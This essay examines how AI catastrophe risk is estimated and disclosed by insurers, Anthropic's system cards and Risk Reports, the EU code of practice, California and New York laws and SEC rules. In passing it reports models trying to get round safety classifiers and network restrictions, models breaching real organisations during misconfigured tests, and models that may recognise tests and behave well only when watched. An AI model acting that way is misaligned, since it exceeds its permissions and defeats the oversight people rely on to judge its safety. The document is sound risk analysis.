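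*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) is the source of the widely reported figure that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent". Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) defines silent exposure as risk that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude. The share is worrying, but the total exposure is unknown. Trout and colleagues also cite a view that many insurers have no data on their exposure to AI, which makes the 90% hard to verify. Hindustan Times attributes the figure to the broker Aon, but three Aon employees co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two mentions may not be independent.

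The second figure comes from a scenario, with no stated probability, in which a catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. Most of the cost would come afterwards, as insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI, governments reacted and investors sold their shares. A loss of $3 trillion would be about 2% of US output over the five years, which is not implausible for a serious economic shock.

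The step from billions to trillions is less well supported. Trout and colleagues cite the September 11 attacks as a precedent, because terrorism cover became hard to get afterwards and some construction projects and airlines came to a halt. But by their figures, the deaths and destroyed property cost $56 billion in today's money and the total was about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. In the AI scenario, a total of $3 trillion would be 30 times the direct damage. For losses on that scale, they cite two University of Cambridge studies, from 2014 and 2015, which are themselves scenarios of cyber attacks.

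An analyst could separate the two steps by giving the economic reaction its own probability. If a catastrophe caused $100 billion of direct damage and had a 20% chance of setting off a further $3 trillion of losses, its expected cost would be $700 billion, compared with $160 billion if that chance were 2%. The reaction matters far more to the result than the exact size of the direct damage, and there is very little evidence about it.

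The report's publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also has a commercial interest. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Its chief executive, who told Fortune (2025) that insurance for agents was about to be big business, and another founder are co-authors of the report. The report urges insurers to offer more AI cover and to reward customers who meet safety standards, and it discloses that AIUC maintains one of those standards.

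The other co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with people from insurers and universities. Their expertise makes the report somewhat more credible, but it states that only the lead author necessarily endorses every claim. AI companies might also benefit from the government backstops the report suggests exploring.

Some people in the insurance industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses cannot adopt AI until someone has quantified and managed the risk. His reply gives a reason to want insurance but does not support the $100 billion figure.

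People outside insurance have a similar dispute. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a swarm of agents taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

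The sceptics can point to the record so far. The insurer Allianz's *AI Risk* describes the risk as rising fast but losses as still lagging behind. AIUC's own analysis suggests that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though it warns that the data are noisy. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly.

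A record without failures is much better evidence against frequent, separate failures than against a rare shared one. In the example with 1,000 companies, ten years without a failure would have a 1 in 22,000 chance if the companies failed independently, and a 99% chance if they could fail only together.

Tests could provide evidence sooner. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing, in which engineers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the error spreads through the rest of the system. An insurer that ran such tests on a sample of its customers' systems would have a better basis for choosing between the 5% and the 50% in its disaster scenario.

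## What developers report and what the law asks for

Insurers, investors and regulators depend heavily on developers for information about frontier models. Developers publish hundreds of pages of test results, but they mostly state the overall risk in words or capability levels, and the law generally allows this. The EU's code of practice accepts a rating such as "moderate". Laws in California and New York define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but do not require developers to estimate how likely one is. American securities rules, in contrast, have required figures for potential losses from changes in interest rates and exchange rates since the 1990s.

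### What the main documents contain

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, less often, a Risk Report that covers all its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that each card updates the most recent Risk Report. The *Risk Report* (2026) published in August presents its case about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as a set of numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed.

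Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, uses capability levels. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework ties several of these levels to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The table compares the two policies with the Risk Report's main claims about misalignment.

| Content | Anthropic's claims about misalignment | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
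|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | In words, such as "very unlikely" | No | No |
| Size of loss | In words, such as "catastrophic" | At least thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | In words, such as "severe" |
| Range | No | No | No |
| Sensitivity analysis | No, but a separate section lists limitations | No | No |
| Scenarios | Specific pathways to harm | Outlined in the capability levels | Outlined in the capability levels |
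| Tail measure | No | No | No |

The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because a policy sets out when a company will act and is not a risk estimate. The two companies apply the levels to test results in their reports on individual models.

System cards contain many numbers, mostly about what a model can do or how often it misbehaves. For example, Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, 10 million responses could include nearly 1,000 attempts. The rate doesn't measure how much damage an attempt might do.

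Ratings for different dangers are also hard to compare. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" after safeguards. A reader can't tell whether that is higher or lower than a "low" risk from misalignment, and can't add the two risks together.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and as low for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The higher risk rating does not necessarily mean that the newer model behaves worse. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. It was also much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given.

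The rating had already changed to low before Opus 5.5 came out, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 left it there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, refers to the August Risk Report and attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

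| Model | Rating | Anthropic's comparison or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30) | Very low | Higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 24) | Very low | Higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | Low | More uncertainty after the incidents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22) | Low | Unchanged since the August Risk Report |

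The risk had therefore been rising while the label stayed the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports an increase in risk over earlier Sonnet models, and the blogger thezvi quotes a similar comparison for Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. The first rating in the table comes from a separate Anthropic report, which covers only harm that results largely from a model's own actions and excludes deliberate misuse.

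Readers can't tell from these labels how much the risk grew. Suppose "very low" means a chance below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. The label would change if the risk rose from 0.09% to 0.11%, or if it rose 900-fold from 0.001% to 0.9%. A 90-fold rise from 0.001% to 0.09% would not change it. The labels also have no stated time period, so it isn't clear whether they refer to a year, a model's lifetime or something else.

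It may seem odd that uncertainty alone can raise a risk rating, since uncertainty could mean that the danger is smaller than expected. But when the initial estimate is very low, it has much more room to rise than to fall. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's safety tests are reliable and 1% if they are not. With 95% confidence in the tests, the overall risk is:

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%

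If the incidents lower that confidence to 80%, the overall risk more than triples, to about 0.21%. The most likely value is still 0.01%, and nobody has learned anything new about the particular model. A sensitivity analysis could show how much the rating depends on trust in the tests.

A mistake in one risk rating can also carry over to another. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 very low partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but the second rating adds little independent evidence. If the assessment of Fable 5 was too optimistic, the assessment of Opus 5 probably was too.

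### How the claims combine

The Risk Report's argument is also hard to check because it grades likelihood in words. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for its claim that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It grades the problem as unlikely based on experience with earlier models and on its tests of the current models' alignment. It grades the problem as somewhat unlikely based on experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models and on the details of how it trained the current models.

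Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can add up to strong reassurance, but only if they are largely independent. As an illustration, suppose the starting odds are even, that each "somewhat unlikely" would on its own reduce the probability to 30%, and that each "unlikely" would reduce it to 20%. If the four are independent, the odds of misalignment are:

(3/7) × (3/7) × (1/4) × (1/4) ≈ 0.011

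That is a probability of about 1%, which can fairly be called "very unlikely". If all four depend on the same evidence, counting that evidence again adds nothing, so the probability is 20%, which is too high for that description.

Models that recognise when they are being tested could behave well in Anthropic's alignment tests, and earlier generations could have looked safe for the same reason, so these two pieces of evidence may overlap. Anthropic lists four limitations of its assessment: models may be more aware of tests than it believes, have stronger covert abilities than expected, change suddenly as they grow, or be misaligned only in particular situations, which is harder to detect. Readers would learn more if Anthropic also estimated the risk under each of these conditions.

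Another claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that the company has considered the important routes to harm. In a numerical model, a leak term would quantify the risk from the routes left out, but here the company only expresses confidence that they don't matter much.

Personal forecasts from people at Anthropic can't fill the gap. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but describes the risk from current models as low. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the chief executive in September 2025 put the chance that AI would turn out very badly at 25%, which for him included severe misuse and the destabilisation of society. These figures cover future systems and, in Amodei's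 case, a wider set of outcomes, so they are compatible with a low rating today. But if Hubinger is right, the risk will at some point have to rise from "low" to a level most people would consider intolerable, and the labels don't show how quickly that is happening.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring a risk estimate. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its safety chapter requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

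The estimate does not have to contain a number. The code gives three examples of acceptable formats:

- a rating, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of descriptions, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact
- a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros

These formats contain very different amounts of information. A 1–2% chance of €10–20 billion in damage implies an expected harm between €100 million and €400 million, which nobody could calculate from the word "moderate". Even the numerical version can hide a heavy tail, because a single pair of ranges may cover both a common loss and a much rarer, larger one.

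The code also requires a safety margin. The margin must take into account gains in ability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin has to be, so one company could choose a twofold margin and another a fourfold one, and both might be able to justify their choice.

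The code's closest requirement to a sensitivity analysis is that a company explain when its reasons for accepting a risk would stop being valid. A company might write that its decision depends on criminals rarely getting through its customer checks, but it would not have to calculate how much the risk rises if they get through twice as often. The code does not require VaR, expected shortfall or exceedance probability.

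Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods could become stricter over time. If numerical risk models improve and more developers adopt them, a company that gives only a one-word rating may find it harder to argue that its method meets the standard.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law covers only certain kinds of incident, including those in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

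New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds as California's law. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the same incident could have counted as catastrophic under California's law but not under New York's.

Both laws set a loss threshold x, at $1 billion or 50 people, but neither asks for the exceedance probability, P(L > x). SB 53 covers only "material" risks, without stating how likely an incident has to be to count as one. A developer could therefore comply without estimating whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

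The laws also do not distinguish incidents just above the threshold from far worse ones. In the earlier example of a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.25, about one in 18 losses above $1 billion would exceed $10 billion. Conversely, 1,000 separate frauds of $20 million each would cost $20 billion, but none would reach the threshold. A yearly total such as Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion therefore doesn't show how likely a catastrophe as the laws define it is.

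California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. Anthropic uses one compliance framework to cover both this law and the EU code. Neither California nor New York requires a sensitivity analysis or a tail-risk measure.

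One part of SB 53 may even encourage vague language. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is sensible, but a lawyer might still prefer "low" to "0.01%" because it is much easier to argue afterwards that "low" was not false.

Illinois adds an audit requirement. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but cannot check a probability or loss estimate that the company never made.

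### How securities rules treat market risk

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required figures for market risk since 1997. The rule, Item 305 of Regulation S-K, applies to companies with a material exposure to changes in interest rates, exchange rates or prices, and exempts the smallest. A company can choose among three formats:

| Format | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Table | The fair value of its holdings and their expected cash flows, by maturity date |
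| Sensitivity analysis | The possible loss if rates or prices change, normally by at least 10% |
| Value at risk | The loss that a market move would not exceed with a stated probability, normally at least 95% |

The company also has to describe its model and main assumptions, explain the method's limitations and discuss important changes since the previous year. If it reports VaR, it must add some context, which it can do by stating how often actual losses exceeded the VaR. With a daily VaR at 95%, a company should expect larger losses on 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If losses exceed it on 40 days, the VaR is evidently too low.

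Anthropic's finances can illustrate the sensitivity format. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. If those were bonds with an average of one year left to maturity, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce their value by roughly $190 million.

For other risks, the SEC requires only a discussion, and a company doesn't have to state how likely any of them is. Under Item 105 of the same regulation, the company must describe the material factors that make its shares risky, in plain English and under clear headings. A discussion longer than 15 pages also needs a summary of no more than two pages.

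Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. In the first, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. The comparable section of SpaceX's prospectus is 38 pages long, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

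According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These warnings include no probability or amount. Anthropic does give a range for a hard-to-measure quantity elsewhere in the prospectus. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates customers who were breaking its terms of service provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue.

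The warnings in the prospectus sound much more alarming than "low" in a system card, but the two do not necessarily conflict. A company has reason to tell investors about every material danger, however unlikely, because omitting one could lead to a lawsuit. A danger's inclusion in the prospectus is therefore little evidence of how likely it is. thezvi, however, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the prospectus and plays down the danger.

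Even if securities disclosures included numbers, they would be an incomplete guide to catastrophe because they concern losses to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives the offer price as $83 a share. An investor who paid that price can lose at most $83 a share, whether the incident that ruins the company kills 1,000 people or a billion.

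### Whether developers should publish numbers

SaferAI's researchers are among the clearest supporters of numerical estimates, partly because events can prove a number wrong. Numbers would also make it easier to compare developers, since two companies that each call a risk "low" may mean very different things.

Describing a risk in words can hide disagreement about how likely it is. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent later wrote that when he asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

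The usual objection to numerical risk estimates is false precision, which Touzet and colleagues and the *Breakthrough Journal* essay on p(doom) both warn about. Giving a range solves part of this problem, but not if the whole range is a guess. Because there are no past catastrophes to compare with, nobody can check these estimates the way banks check a daily VaR against actual losses. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, a century would most likely pass without a catastrophe.

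Developers could start by checking their estimates for smaller incidents, which are more frequent. Suppose a company lists ten kinds of incident, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and gives each a 1% chance of happening within a year. If three happen that year, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 9,000 if the estimates were right and the incidents were independent. That would be a good reason to trust the company's estimate of catastrophe less, though it wouldn't prove that estimate wrong.

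Gaming is a more serious concern because, as Koessler and colleagues noted, a numerical limit rewards low estimates. If a risk model has a dozen uncertain inputs, a developer can lower the result in many ways without any single choice looking unreasonable. Verbal ratings are even easier to game, since nobody has to show a calculation. Anthropic, however, raised its misalignment rating when it had a strong financial motive not to, about three months before its shares began trading on November 19.

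External checks would make gaming harder, but the auditor needs something definite to check. Hindustan Times reports that after the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that AI systems are safe. He did not specify what level of confidence the company needs. The level could matter a good deal, because Anthropic admits, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that models' awareness of tests is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety.

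The last objection is that detailed estimates might help attackers. Sensitivity analysis could be the most dangerous part of an estimate, because it identifies the step where help would make the most difference. If an analysis of a biological attack showed that one laboratory task accounted for most of the difficulty, a terrorist would know to concentrate on that task. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or trade secrets, provided they describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow.

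That is a good reason to withhold the breakdown, but not the total. An attacker would learn nothing useful from reading that a model adds between 0.01% and 0.5% to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. A developer could publish that range and give the breakdown to a regulator in confidence, much as companies already send the EU's AI Office fuller reports than they publish.
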